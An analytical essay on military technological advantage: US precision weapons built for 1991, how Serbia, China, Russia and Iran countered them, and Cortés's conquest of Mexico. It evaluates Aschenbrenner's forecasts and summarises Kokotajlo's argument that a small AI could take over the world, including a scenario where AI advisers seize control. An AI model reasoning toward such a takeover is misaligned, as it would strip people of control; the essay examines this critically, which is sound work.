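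NATO also faced far more tanks and soldiers than it had. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had over five million people in uniform and the United States had 2.1 million. The United States had once relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference, but by the 1970s the Soviet nuclear arsenal matched its own. European leaders seemed unlikely to approve using nuclear weapons on their own soil in time to stop a breakthrough.

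Harold Brown, who became Secretary of Defense in 1977, and William Perry, his head of research, decided to make up for the Soviets' larger forces with better technology, especially electronics. This became known as the offset strategy. Perry told Congress in 1978 that he wanted American forces to be able to see every important target on the battlefield at any time, hit anything they could see and destroy anything they could hit. Later officials called the strategy the "second offset", counting the nuclear weapons of the 1950s as the first, according to Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*.

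Brown and Perry inherited most of the force of 1991, though they get much of the credit for it. Laser-guided bombs, AWACS radar aircraft, GPS and the M1 tank were all under way before they took office. Their predecessors had also started to set priorities. In 1976 Malcolm Currie, who held Perry's job under President Ford, proposed spending $4.2 billion on research for tactical warfare, almost 40% of the Pentagon's research and development request. Brown and Perry decided which of many underfunded projects mattered most and provided the money to push those through.

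The strategy had many critics. James Fallows, in his 1981 book *National Defense*, mocked the Pentagon's pursuit of a "magic weapon", and more than 100 members of Congress joined a caucus that wanted simpler, cheaper weapons in larger numbers. Boot says that if they had prevailed, the United States would have fought Iraq with roughly equal equipment instead of weapons at least a generation ahead. The critics were wrong about reliability, since solid-state electronics made the new aircraft easier to fly and less likely to break down. It is less certain that equal equipment would have made the war much closer, since the Marines did well with old tanks.

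### The main systems and their dates

The table lists the systems people usually mean by the technology of 1991. AWACS is an airliner with a rotating radar that tracks other aircraft, and JSTARS is a similar airliner whose radar tracks vehicles on the ground. Some of the dates could shift by a year or two depending on what counts as the start.

| System | Work began | First flight or test | In service | State in January 1991 |
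|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bomb | 1964 | 1965 | 1968 (combat trial) | Standard weapon, in its third version |
| AWACS | 1970 | 1972 | 1977 | In full service |
| M1 tank | 1972 | 1976 | 1981 | The Army's main tank, mostly in the improved M1A1 version |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | 1972 | 1976 | 1983 | In service, but not yet used in combat |
| GPS satellite navigation | 1973 | 1978 | 1993 | 16 satellites of at least 24 |
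| F-117 stealth aircraft | 1974 | 1977 (Have Blue demonstrator) | 1983 | 59 delivered |
| JSTARS | 1978 | 1988 | 1997 (planned) | Two test aircraft |

These systems took between four and 20 years to enter service, and the typical one took nine. The laser-guided bomb was by far the quickest because it was made by adding attachments to bombs and aircraft that the Air Force already had. GPS was the slowest because a receiver needs at least four satellites in view to fix its position, so the system could not give continuous coverage until nearly all of its satellites were in orbit.

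The force that fought Iraq was therefore unfinished. GPS had 16 satellites, which left gaps in its coverage. The coalition had only about 840 military receivers and rushed to buy some 6,500 commercial ones at the last minute. The Gulf War Air Power Survey found that about 8% of the munitions dropped in 1991 were guided, some 40 times the share in Vietnam. The rest fell unguided, as bombs had in 1944. The guided munitions went to the most important targets. The F-117 flew 2% of the attack sorties but hit 40% of Iraq's best-defended targets.

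### Assault Breaker

The most ambitious project of the offset strategy was DARPA's Assault Breaker, which ran from 1978 to 1982. Soviet doctrine called for attacking in waves, with fresh tank forces ready to exploit any gap the first wave opened. NATO wanted to destroy those forces while they were still far behind the front. Otherwise, its troops would have to wait until the tanks came into view, and would then be outnumbered by at least three to one.

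Assault Breaker linked together four things that the armed services had been developing separately:

1. An aircraft flying behind NATO's lines watched the enemy's rear with a radar called Pave Mover, which could track moving vehicles and make images of stationary ones.
2. The radar data went to a ground station. Operators there combined them with other intelligence, chose a target and ordered a launch before the tanks had moved on.
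3. A ballistic missile with a range of 100 kilometres or so flew towards the tanks. It steered by inertial guidance, which works out a missile's position from its own movements, while Pave Mover tracked both missile and tanks and sent corrections.
4. Above the tanks, the missile released up to 20 small weapons, called submunitions, that looked for the heat of a tank. One type flew straight into its target. Another, called Skeet, fired a metal slug at the thin armour on top.

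Air defence crews had long used radar to track a target and guide a missile to it at the same time. In 1975, Leland Strom, a radar expert at DARPA, suggested that the same method could work against tanks. DARPA did not fund the idea until May 1978, after a panel of outside scientists had recommended a demonstration. Robert Fossum, the agency's director, approved it although he worried that the system was "fragile" because so many untested links had to work during a battle. Congress doubted that the Pentagon could manage the project and withheld funding for a year, so DARPA started with its own money.

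*DARPA Technical Accomplishments* (Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman, 1991) describes four phases of testing. Engineers first checked that the components existed and could in principle do the job. They then tested the components in parallel, with two companies competing on each major part. For instance, crews flew the submunitions' heat sensors over tanks in helicopters to see whether the sensors could tell a tank from its surroundings. In the third phase, missiles flew with inertial guidance alone, then with radar corrections, then with submunitions on board. The last phase tested the parts together against real tanks at White Sands, New Mexico.

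The test results were mixed. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* counts 14 flights in 1981 and 1982, most of which had problems. The radar software was much harder to write than expected, which delayed the project by about a year. In the final test, in late 1982, five submunitions hit five parked tanks, with a radar on the ground standing in for the airborne one. Skeet hit nothing in the final tests. The engineers had shown that each part of the system could work, but they never tested the whole system against a column of moving tanks, the target they had designed it for.

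Nobody built the complete system, partly because the submunitions still had to shrink to fit inside a missile warhead. The larger obstacle was that Assault Breaker required the Army and the Air Force to depend on each other. The Army would have to rely on an Air Force radar to find its targets, and the Air Force would have to spend its time guiding Army missiles instead of bombing the tanks itself. Both had other priorities for their money, such as the M1 tank and the F-16 fighter, and one general told a DARPA manager in 1978 that "the Army doesn't like missiles".

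The services took the parts they wanted. Pave Mover became JSTARS, which the Air Force flew and both services used. The plan for a joint missile ended in 1984, when the Air Force left to pursue its own cruise missile. The Army went ahead with a ballistic missile, ATACMS, but loaded it with bomblets for use against troops and light equipment. A version with tank-hunting submunitions reached the Army in small numbers in 2002, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2003.

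In its timeline entry *Assault Breaker*, DARPA says the programme laid the foundation for several highly successful weapons. That is true of JSTARS. In 1991 the two test aircraft flew 49 sorties. During the battle for Khafji, one of them spotted a column of 80 Iraqi vehicles heading for the town, and coalition aircraft then attacked the column. The Army also fired 32 ATACMS missiles at air defences, supply sites, artillery and bridges. But the JSTARS radar did not guide these missiles, which could not seek out tanks. The coalition still depended on pilots to destroy armour from the air, usually with one weapon per tank.

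### People, training and organisation

After Vietnam, the armed forces were in poor shape to use any of this. Conscription ended in 1973, and at first the all-volunteer force could not find enough recruits. About half the people serving in the Army and Marine Corps had not finished high school. In 1980 more than a quarter of service members were using illegal drugs.

Recovery took most of the following decade. From 1979 Major General Maxwell Thurman, the new head of Army recruiting, pressed Congress for higher pay and college scholarships. The Navy began random drug testing in 1981, and the other services followed. By 1990, 97% of Army recruits had finished high school, and by 1992 drug use had fallen to 3.4%.

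Training changed just as much. The Air Force had learned from experience that pilots were most likely to be shot down in their first ten combat missions. In 1975 it started Red Flag, a series of mock air wars in Nevada, so that pilots could fly those missions against fellow Americans who used Soviet tactics. In 1981 the Army opened its National Training Center, the Mojave Desert site of the mock battles Biddle cited. Lasers replaced bullets there, and computers recorded every move so that umpires could tell the visiting battalions afterwards what they had done wrong.

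The Army also rewrote its doctrine, its official ideas about how to fight. Its 1976 manual called for falling back gradually before a Soviet attack, and many officers disliked it. In 1982 General Donn Starry replaced it with AirLand Battle, which called for seizing the initiative, outmanoeuvring the enemy and striking his rear forces at the same time as his front. Starry's idea of deep attack relied on the kind of long-range sensors and missiles that DARPA was testing, and he supported Assault Breaker. Malkasian thinks later strategists gave AirLand Battle too little credit for 1991 because the bombing impressed them so much.

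None of these reforms made the services good at working together, as the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran showed. On 24 April 1980, eight Navy helicopters with mostly Marine pilots set out to meet Air Force transport planes and Army commandos in the Iranian desert. Three helicopters broke down or turned back, which left one fewer than the plan required, and the commander called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter struck a transport plane, and eight men died. By then American pilots had been using laser-guided bombs for 12 years and AWACS had been in service for three.

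The 1983 invasion of Grenada succeeded despite serious mistakes. In 1986 Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act, which gave each regional commander authority over the forces of every service in his region. It also required officers to serve on a joint staff before becoming generals or admirals. Schwarzkopf took over the Middle East command in 1988, only two years before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

Biddle and his critics disagreed about how much of the 1991 result came from skill, but either way, these reforms took as long to carry out as the hardware took to develop. Conscription ended in the same year that work on GPS began.

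### Where the years went

The F-117 and JSTARS both grew out of DARPA projects of the mid-1970s, but only the F-117 was finished by 1991. The table divides their histories into phases, some of which overlapped. The dates come from the two studies by Van Atta and colleagues, except for the first F-117 unit, where the table uses the usual date.

| Phase | F-117 | JSTARS |
|---|---|---|
| Research and design studies | 1974–76 (2 years) | 1975–78 (3 years) |
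| Demonstration | 1976–79 (3 years) | 1978–82 (4 years) |
| Agreeing on what to build | Almost no delay | 1982–85 (3 years) |
| Building the first aircraft | 1978–81 (3 years) | 1985–88 (3 years) |
| Further testing | 1981–83 (2 years) | 1988–96 (8 years) |
| Production and crew training | 1981–90 (9 years) | From 1993 |

(Training has no dates of its own because crews trained on each aircraft as it arrived. The first JSTARS crews did much of their learning in the Gulf War itself.)

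The scientific part of the stealth project went quickly. In 1975 Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, read a newly translated paper by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that showed how to calculate the radar reflection of certain shapes. In less than six weeks, Lockheed turned the paper's formulas into a computer program that let it design an aircraft out of flat panels and predict how visible it would be to radar. The company won the contract for two small demonstrators, called Have Blue, in 1976 and flew the first one 20 months later. Both eventually crashed, but by then they had proved that the idea worked.

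To keep up the pace, Perry had the Air Force order the real aircraft without the normal development stage and accepted that it would have faults to fix later. He chaired a review every two months and overruled officials who were delaying the programme. Secrecy helped because officials did not have to defend the budget in public each year, and only small subcommittees of Congress knew about the programme. Money was plentiful too, since Brown had agreed that the technology, rather than the budget, should set the schedule. The first F-117 arrived in 1981.

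But secrecy and money did not guarantee speed. The Army's tank-hunting submunition began as a secret programme in 1984 and took 18 years to reach the troops. In 1986 the Air Force began developing a stealthy cruise missile for all three services, and the estimated price per missile rose from $728,000 to more than $2 million before the Pentagon cancelled it in 1994. The F-117 had simpler politics because only one service was going to use it, and only to bomb well-defended targets at night. Even so, the Air Force had agreed to take part only if the money did not come out of the F-16's budget.

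JSTARS lost three years while the Army, the Air Force and Congress argued over what it should do and which aircraft should carry it. After JSTARS succeeded in the Gulf War, Congress wanted to buy it faster, but the Air Force refused because the war had exposed problems that needed more work. The Air Force was probably right. When JSTARS flew over Bosnia in 1996, Pentagon testers found that it struggled to reach its normal operating height and needed more runway than a standard NATO airfield had.

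Drones were the worst case. The Army's Aquila, a small drone for finding targets, became almost ten times more expensive as officers added requirements, and the Army gave up on it in 1987. Meanwhile, the Navy had bought an Israeli drone, the Pioneer, based on an earlier DARPA design. Pioneers flew nearly 300 reconnaissance sorties in the Gulf War.

Some of the delay was a choice. The Air Force received 59 F-117s over nine years, and a country at war would have built them faster. Other delays would have been harder to avoid. The senior American commanders of 1991 had all served in Vietnam and had taken 20 years or more to rise from junior officers to generals. A crash programme could not have produced people with that experience sooner.

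Fielding time depends on which breakthrough we count from. The Gulf War came 23 years after the first combat trial of laser-guided bombs and 16 years after Lockheed's stealth calculations. Both figures are upper limits, because Saddam Hussein chose the date of the war. The United States might have won almost as easily in 1988, when it had most of the same tanks, aircraft and training but fewer GPS satellites and no JSTARS. The fielding time would then be 13 to 20 years. Aschenbrenner's forecast requires AI to compress the whole process into a few years, including the engineering, the arguments between the services and the training of commanders.

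## How opponents adapted to precision weapons after 1991

The American force that beat Iraq took 13 to 20 years to build, and how long it stayed ahead depended on how later opponents adapted. Serbia hid its army, China built missiles that could reach American bases and ships, Russia jammed satellite navigation, and Iran stockpiled thousands of missiles and buried many of them.

### Kosovo, 1999

NATO began bombing Serbia on 24 March 1999 to stop its attacks on the Albanian population of Kosovo, then a Serbian province. President Clinton had said he did not intend to send troops to fight there. With no invasion to repel, Serbian commanders could scatter their tanks among villages and woods instead of massing them.

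Pilots found these vehicles very hard to spot. One NATO pilot, in an account published by NDU Press (2019), a US military publisher, recalls staying above 10,000 feet to avoid Serbian guns and shoulder-fired missiles. From there he watched troops take civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules forbade him to attack, and drive them from village to village to carry out ethnic cleansing. He also saw more decoys as the war went on.

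When the bombing stopped on 10 June, the Pentagon believed it had destroyed 41% of Serbian tanks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force*. Investigators then went to Kosovo to look for the wrecks. NATO's revised figures, which a British minister gave to Parliament (Hansard, 2000), were lower. The figures in an Air Force draft leaked to Newsweek and summarized by Democracy Now! were lower still.

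| | Pentagon claim, June 1999 | NATO: hit, September 1999 | NATO: wrecks found | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 122 | 93, including self-propelled guns | 14, plus 12 self-propelled guns | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 222 | 153 | 12 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 454 | (not given) | (not given) | 20 |

Newsweek said the Air Force had suppressed the draft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* replied that the draft was a working paper from one team, and that NATO later combined its data with other evidence. The Independent reported that General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, told reporters that several sources confirmed the 67 hits for which his team had found no wreck. The Air Force said the Serbs had removed the missing vehicles.

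If the Pentagon's percentage was right, Serbia had about 300 tanks in the area. The wrecks amount to 5% of them, and NATO's figure to at most 31%, if every vehicle on its list was a tank. Bombing had destroyed 48% of the Iraqi tanks in 1991, so hiding worked by either estimate.

But most of the weapons that hiding defeated were unguided. According to a letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine, of the 956 munitions that NATO used against the tanks its pilots claimed, only 40 were guided.

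Serbia's air defence crews survived in a similar way. American HARM missiles home in on radar signals, so the crews kept their radars off most of the time, although this left them unable to aim. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* describes how NATO jammed the early-warning radars in response. This sometimes forced the crews to switch on their missile-guidance radars, which exposed them to attack.

On 27 March, the fourth night of the war, one of these crews shot down an F-117 near Belgrade with an S-125, a Soviet missile system from the early 1960s. The crew's commander later said that he had moved the battery often and switched on its guidance radar only for seconds at a time. NATO had also sent stealth aircraft along similar routes night after night. The F-117 was the first stealth aircraft ever shot down, but NATO lost only one other manned aircraft to enemy fire in about 38,000 sorties.

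Serbia gave in after 78 days of bombing. By then NATO had moved on to bridges, power stations and factories, which Serbia could not hide. Malkasian credits the air campaign with forcing the concession, although Kosovar fighters were also active on the ground. Russia's refusal to rescue Serbia and growing talk of an invasion probably mattered too. Serbia saved most of its army but had to withdraw it from Kosovo, and Slobodan Milošević stayed in power for another 16 months.

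### China's missile force

China wanted to be able to take Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so hiding its forces would not be enough. Its generals had seen in the Gulf War how badly a large army with old equipment could fare. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* lists the lessons in the Chinese army's encyclopedia, which included controlling the electromagnetic spectrum, treating air attack as a strategic weapon, coordinating the services, and using deception, fortifications and minefields effectively.

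In January 1993 China's leaders changed the military's strategic guidelines, which set out what kind of war it should prepare for. The new guidelines called for winning "local wars" under high-technology conditions, meaning short regional wars against a modern opponent. China bought Russian fighters and air defence missiles while its own industry learned to make better ones. China also built up hundreds of short-range ballistic missiles opposite Taiwan.

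The missiles exploited a weakness in the 1991 campaign, which had depended on Saudi ports and airfields that Iraq left alone. China wanted to be able to hit the airfields before American aircraft took off, and the carriers before they came within range. (The dates below are approximate, since China seldom announces when a weapon enters service.)

| System | In service | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
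| S-300 air defence missile, from Russia | 1993 | Aircraft near Chinese cities and bases |
| HQ-9 air defence missile | About 2000 | The same, without relying on Russian supplies |
| DF-21D ballistic missile | About 2010 | Aircraft carriers 1,500 km away |
| DF-26 ballistic missile | About 2016 | Bases as far away as Guam |

By the mid-2010s, according to Malkasian, the US military generally accepted that it could no longer count on the air dominance it had enjoyed since 1991. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work called for a "third offset" to restore the US lead, with AI and autonomous systems among its main technologies.

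China has not tested its response to precision weapons in war. It last fought a major war in 1979, and The Diplomat argues that its army drew the wrong main lesson from Iraq's defeat by concentrating on technology and joint operations more than on basic military skill. If Biddle is right about 1991, that could be a serious mistake. But China can deter American forces without matching them if it persuades American planners that their losses in a repeat of 1991 would be too high. According to Malkasian, it has done so.

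### Jamming in Ukraine

Cloud and smoke blocked the laser beams that guided bombs in 1991, so the Air Force wanted a bomb that worked in any weather. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* traces the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) to that lesson. JDAM is a kit that steers an ordinary bomb by GPS. The Excalibur artillery shell and the rocket-launched GLSDB bomb also use GPS.

Satellite guidance solved the weather problem but could be jammed. GPS signals come from about 20,000 kilometres away and are extremely faint when they arrive, so a fairly low-power transmitter on the ground can drown them out. A weapon that loses the signal can fall back on inertial guidance, but small errors add up and it drifts off course.

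The clearest measurements come from Ukraine's use of Excalibur shells. A Ukrainian study of nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023 found that the share hitting their targets fell from 55% in January to 6% in August, according to a New York Times report relayed by Kyiv Post. The August figure may be too low because data for the later months were incomplete. However, other Ukrainian assessments also put the success rate below 10%, according to a Washington Post article in the Sun Journal. Ukraine stopped using the shells in 2023.

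The Japan Times (2024) reported that GLSDB also worked well at first and then lost accuracy as Russia adapted. JDAMs may have been affected too, but RUSI's evidence comes from leaked American documents, which do not include a comparable hit rate.

Russia needed only months to defeat the GPS-guided Excalibur shell in Ukraine, but it had already been working on GPS jammers for years when the US Army first fired the shell in combat in 2007. In 2023 it only had to find the right settings and put enough jammers near the front.

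Ukraine compensated largely with drones. In his introduction to *War and the Modern Battlefield* (Jones and Daniels, 2025), the historian Eliot Cohen describes Ukraine going from a few hundred drones at the start of the war to making millions a year. Russia did the same. Each side jammed the other's radio links, and both then turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and need no radio signal. By March 2026 Iran was using such drones too.

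Precision warfare continued in Ukraine in 2025 and 2026 despite jamming. Cohen describes a battlefield so full of drones that vehicles could hardly move, with missiles and drones from both sides reaching deep into enemy territory. Precision weapons had become cheap enough for both armies to have them in large numbers, and this did more than jamming to end any one-sided advantage.

### Iran's missiles

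Aschenbrenner's second example of a decisive technological lead is the night of 13 April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of a 300-missile Iranian attack. The 99% figure came from Israel, and more than half of the 300 were slow drones. Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, which are much harder to stop, and a few hit an air base.

Later attacks relied more on ballistic missiles, and more got through. On 1 October 2024 Iran fired between 180 and 200 of them, and at least 20 landed on the Nevatim air base. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, starting a 12-day war. *Shielded by Fire*, by JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, reports that Iran fired 574 missiles. Israel and the United States intercepted 273, and 49 hit populated areas, bases or infrastructure. The other 252 probably failed or fell where they could do little harm.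 The defences stopped about 85% of the rest.

The largest test began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran. According to *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026), Iran fired about 1,560 ballistic missiles and 3,770 drones at more than a dozen countries in the first weeks. Cicurel estimates that the defenders intercepted over 90% of them. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that some Gulf states were reporting interception rates of 80% to 90%.

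Iran found several ways around these defences:

- It switched to cluster warheads, which scatter between 24 and 80 small bombs at high altitude. To be sure of stopping them, a defender has to hit the missile above the atmosphere, and only two types of interceptor in the region could do that.
- It struck the radars on which the interceptors depended, including one in Qatar worth about $1.1 billion. Drones may have reached several of them by flying below the area the radars covered.
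- It attacked ships in and around the Strait of Hormuz, where 14 of 26 known shots hit. Traffic through the strait almost stopped.

In the first two weeks, 3% of the ballistic missiles fired at Israel hit populated areas. From 13 to 22 March, the hit rate was about 27%. That increase overstates the danger, because the bomblets could not penetrate shelters and Israel chose to let some through to save interceptors. Still, a defender that has to ration interceptors is much weaker than the 99% figure suggests.

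American and Israeli forces had also improved since 1991, when the coalition could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed a single mobile Scud launcher. Israeli officials said Iran had about 300 launchers on 3 March and 160 on 11 March. Iran fired more than 430 ballistic missiles on the first day but averaged fewer than 30 a day in the second week.

### Interceptor stocks and buried missiles

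Iran's most effective response was to make the defenders use up their interceptors. In June 2025 the United States fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude. This was about a quarter of its stock. In 2026 it also used large numbers of Patriot interceptors, which work at lower altitudes.

By late July the United States had between 759 and 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its pre-war stock, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported, citing CSIS estimates. It also had between 234 and 278 THAAD interceptors, down from 452 before the war. These counts are rough, since in April CSIS had put the pre-war THAAD stock at only 360, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Used Over Half of Its Advanced Missile Interceptors During Iran War* (2026).

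CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that Patriot and THAAD stocks will take at least three years to recover. American factories make about 650 Patriot interceptors a year. Each costs $4 million, while an Iranian Shahed drone costs between $50,000 and $70,000. The shortage did not cripple the campaign against Iran. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, written during the spring ceasefire, concluded that the United States had enough missiles for this war under any plausible scenario, and that the risk lay in a future war. In July, after fighting had resumed, Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* found that Iranian attacks had caused casualties and extensive damage to bases without reducing American operations.

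Iran kept many of its missiles underground to protect them. American and Israeli bombs collapsed tunnel entrances, but satellite images later showed that Iran had dug out some of the entrances. World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026), summarizing a Wall Street Journal report of 15 November, gives an American estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 remaining missiles. The Times of Israel's *Iran producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month* cites a Western official's figure of at least 1,700, and says that Iran had fired at least 2,200.

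These numbers are hard to reconcile. A former Pentagon official told the Journal that even 1,500 missiles would be more than half the estimated pre-war arsenal, which puts that estimate under 3,000. But even if bombing had destroyed no missiles, Iran would have needed about 3,300 at the start to fire 2,200 and still have 1,500 left after building 50 a month for eight and a half months. Either the pre-war estimate was too low or the current one is too high, and American intelligence agencies have low confidence in theirs.

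Whatever the true number, Iran could still attack. On 21 November it said it had hit two Patriot radars in Bahrain. Bahrain said it had intercepted several attacks and that falling debris had caused minor damage, but it also reported a fire at an industrial site (Global Times, *IRGC says targeted US positions at 2 bases in Bahrain*, 2026).

### How long the answers took

Answer time runs from the breakthrough, which in most of these cases came long before the opponent first faced the weapon.

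| Answer | Time from first facing or studying the weapon | Time from the breakthrough | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian dispersal and decoys | Weeks | 31 years after the first combat trial of laser-guided bombs | Saved most of the army but not Kosovo |
| Russian jamming of Excalibur | About a year | 16 years after the shell's first combat use | Cut hits from 55% to about 6% |
| Iranian cluster warheads and attacks on radars | 23 months after the April 2024 attack | More than 25 years after Israel first tested its Arrow interceptor | More hits and fewer interceptors, but most attacks still failed |
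| Chinese missiles and air defences | About 25 years after the Gulf War | Almost 50 years after the laser-guided bomb trial | American planners no longer expect air dominance |

The countries that adapted quickly relied on earlier preparation. Yugoslavia had planned since the Cold War to fight a stronger invader from dispersed positions, and Russia already had its jammers. A country facing a weapon that nobody had foreseen would have less relevant preparation to draw on. But tunnels, decoys and dispersed forces help against many kinds of weapon, so a government can prepare them without knowing what its rival will invent.

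Precision strike was ready by 1988 at the earliest, and China had a credible counter by about 2015, so the advantage was usable against China for roughly 25 years. *Situational Awareness* puts the coalition's lead over Iraq at a similar 20 to 30 years. The two figures should be close if a rival improves at the ordinary pace. The match may be partly luck, because China started from a different position and chose not to copy the American force.

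American air power helped topple the Taliban within weeks in 2001 and defeat Iraq's army again in 2003, but Afghan and Iraqi insurgents then fought the occupying troops for years with roadside bombs and ambushes, which needed little advanced technology. Malkasian notes that the strategist Lawrence Freedman had warned in 1998 that weaker opponents would try to inflict pain, gain time and wear down American political support.

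The advantage in open battle has lasted much longer against weaker countries than it did against China. In 2026, 35 years after the Gulf War, an air campaign destroyed most of Iran's conventional forces, but it did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz or eliminate Iran's missiles.

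## Cortés in Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and within two and a half years he and his allies had brought down an empire of several million people. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 was far richer than Iraq and had more troops, but Cortés had neither advantage.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo wrote his 2020 post against the view that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. He had heard versions of this view from Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, who also research the future of AI. One version, which he later nicknamed the China argument, is that China is far more capable than any single person yet cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be vastly more capable than any person to do so.

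From the conquistadors he drew four lessons. A small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world in a short time, even though:

- it has a tiny share of the world's resources and power
- its technology and cunning are better than its opponents', but not by much
- it knows very little about the place it is attacking
- its own leaders are fighting one another.

Kokotajlo used "cunning" to mean skill in strategy and diplomacy, such as knowing when one can get away with breaking a promise. He did not think technology was enough. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country much better. He also thought it unlikely that one small region had produced so many born geniuses at once, so he guessed that the difference was experience. Spaniards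 had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, while the rulers of Mexico had never dealt with invaders from overseas.

He warned that he was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail. He had written the post from Wikipedia articles.

The post is about a small AI that takes power for itself. In one of its scenarios, two groups of people go to war, and the group with AI advisers wins but then finds that the advisers are in charge. Aschenbrenner cites the same conquests but has in mind people who stay in control of the AI and use it against other people, so he needs the precedent to support a different claim.

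### From the coast to the siege

Cortés had a licence to explore the coast and bring captives back to work in Cuba, but not to conquer. McCaa (1994) quotes the licence in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*. His eleven ships anchored off the Gulf coast on 22 April 1519, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)*. He had 13 horses and a few cannon, and he destroyed the ships so that his men could not retreat.

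The Mexica, the people of the island city of Tenochtitlan, dominated the Aztec empire. They collected tribute from subject towns over much of central Mexico, but they had never subdued Tlaxcala, a group of towns to the east. Tlaxcala first fought the Spaniards and then allied with them. By Kokotajlo's count, Cortés won seven pitched battles before he reached the capital, against forces five to 50 times as large as his own. Kokotajlo also thought that Tlaxcala could have wiped Cortés out by attacking for several days, if it had wanted to.

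In November 1519 Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, which had more than 200,000 inhabitants. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him as a guest. Cortés took Moctezuma hostage and tried for some months to rule through him.

The following spring the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez, with a force twice the size of Cortés's, to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, beat Narváez in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army. Meanwhile, the men he had left in the capital massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned and was trapped there with them. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards and their Tlaxcalan allies fought their way out, and the Mexica nearly annihilated them. Moctezuma had died shortly before. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards murdered him, while Spanish accounts blame stones thrown by his own people.

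The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala. Moctezuma's brother Cuitlahuac, the new ruler, was trying to unite all the native states against them, but according to McCaa, a Tlaxcalan ruler, Maxixcatzin, persuaded his people to stay loyal to Cortés. Over the next few months more Spaniards arrived by sea, smallpox spread across central Mexico, and Cortés won over or defeated one subject town after another. He returned to the Valley of Mexico around the new year.

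When the siege began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon and 13 brigantines (small warships with sails and oars). Kokotajlo estimates that he also had 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous allies and faced 80,000 to 300,000 Mexica warriors with 400 canoes. At most about one in 80 of the besiegers was therefore Spanish. The city fell on 13 August.

### What the Spanish equipment did

After the post attracted a lot of attention, Kokotajlo read William Prescott's nineteenth-century history of the conquest. He wrote down his predictions before reading it and graded them afterwards, in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He had expected steel armour to matter most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns. After reading the book, he ranked horses first and added ships in last place, but wondered whether ships belonged much higher.

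Cortés had few horses, but they were very effective on open ground. Mexica foot soldiers had never faced cavalry, and riders could break through a crowd of warriors and reach its commanders. The standard European defence against cavalry was a tight formation of men with long pikes, which took practice.

Steel gave each Spaniard a large advantage at close range. The Mexica worked copper and gold but not iron, and their main hand weapon was a wooden club edged with obsidian, a volcanic glass. The obsidian edge was about as sharp as a steel sword, but it broke against steel and did little damage to mail. Steel swords were also lighter, so the Spaniards could fight closer together.

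Guns mattered less than their reputation suggests. *Predictions questions about conquistadors* gives little credit to the handguns but says the cannon were useful for knocking down fortifications and, to a lesser extent, for firing grapeshot into crowds.

The brigantines may have been indispensable. Tenochtitlan stood in a lake, and an army could reach it on foot only along narrow causeways. In 1520, warriors in canoes attacked the Spaniards from both sides as they retreated along a causeway. A year later the brigantines drove off the canoes and helped to cut off the city's food. Cortés had the ships built specially for the war within months, because the design was old and he had plenty of labour. A shipbuilder among the Spaniards directed the work, and thousands of Tlaxcalan porters carried the timbers over the mountains to the lake.

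The military historian Bret Devereaux, whom a reader quoted in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, puts native American armies thousands of years behind those of the Old World. He thinks a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages as the Spaniards if it could have crossed the ocean. By his estimate, the Spanish lead was dozens of times longer than the coalition's lead over Iraq, which Aschenbrenner puts at 20 or 30 years.

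Kokotajlo replied to a similar objection that he had meant the lead was small "on paper", since both armies consisted mainly of men on foot with shields and hand weapons, and Cortés had nothing like a machine gun. He argued that observers would have underestimated horses and steel, and might underestimate somewhat better drones in the same way. That is a fair warning, but it does not make Mexico a case of dominance from a small lead. The Spaniards' lead was enormous, and they were still routed in June 1520.

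### How the Mexica fought back

According to *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, the Mexica were at first unprepared to fight at night, and they did not appreciate what cannon or warships could do until they had seen them in action. They learned fairly quickly, but usually only after losing a battle.

The main Mexica account of the siege is in the Florentine Codex, which Nahuatl-speaking students compiled in the 1550s under a Spanish friar, Bernardino de Sahagún. Virginia Tech advises caution because a Spaniard oversaw the work. The chapters on the fighting are probably the most reliable. *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend 2003) points out that the old men the students interviewed had probably fought in the war when they were young, but would not have known what Moctezuma's advisers had said in private.

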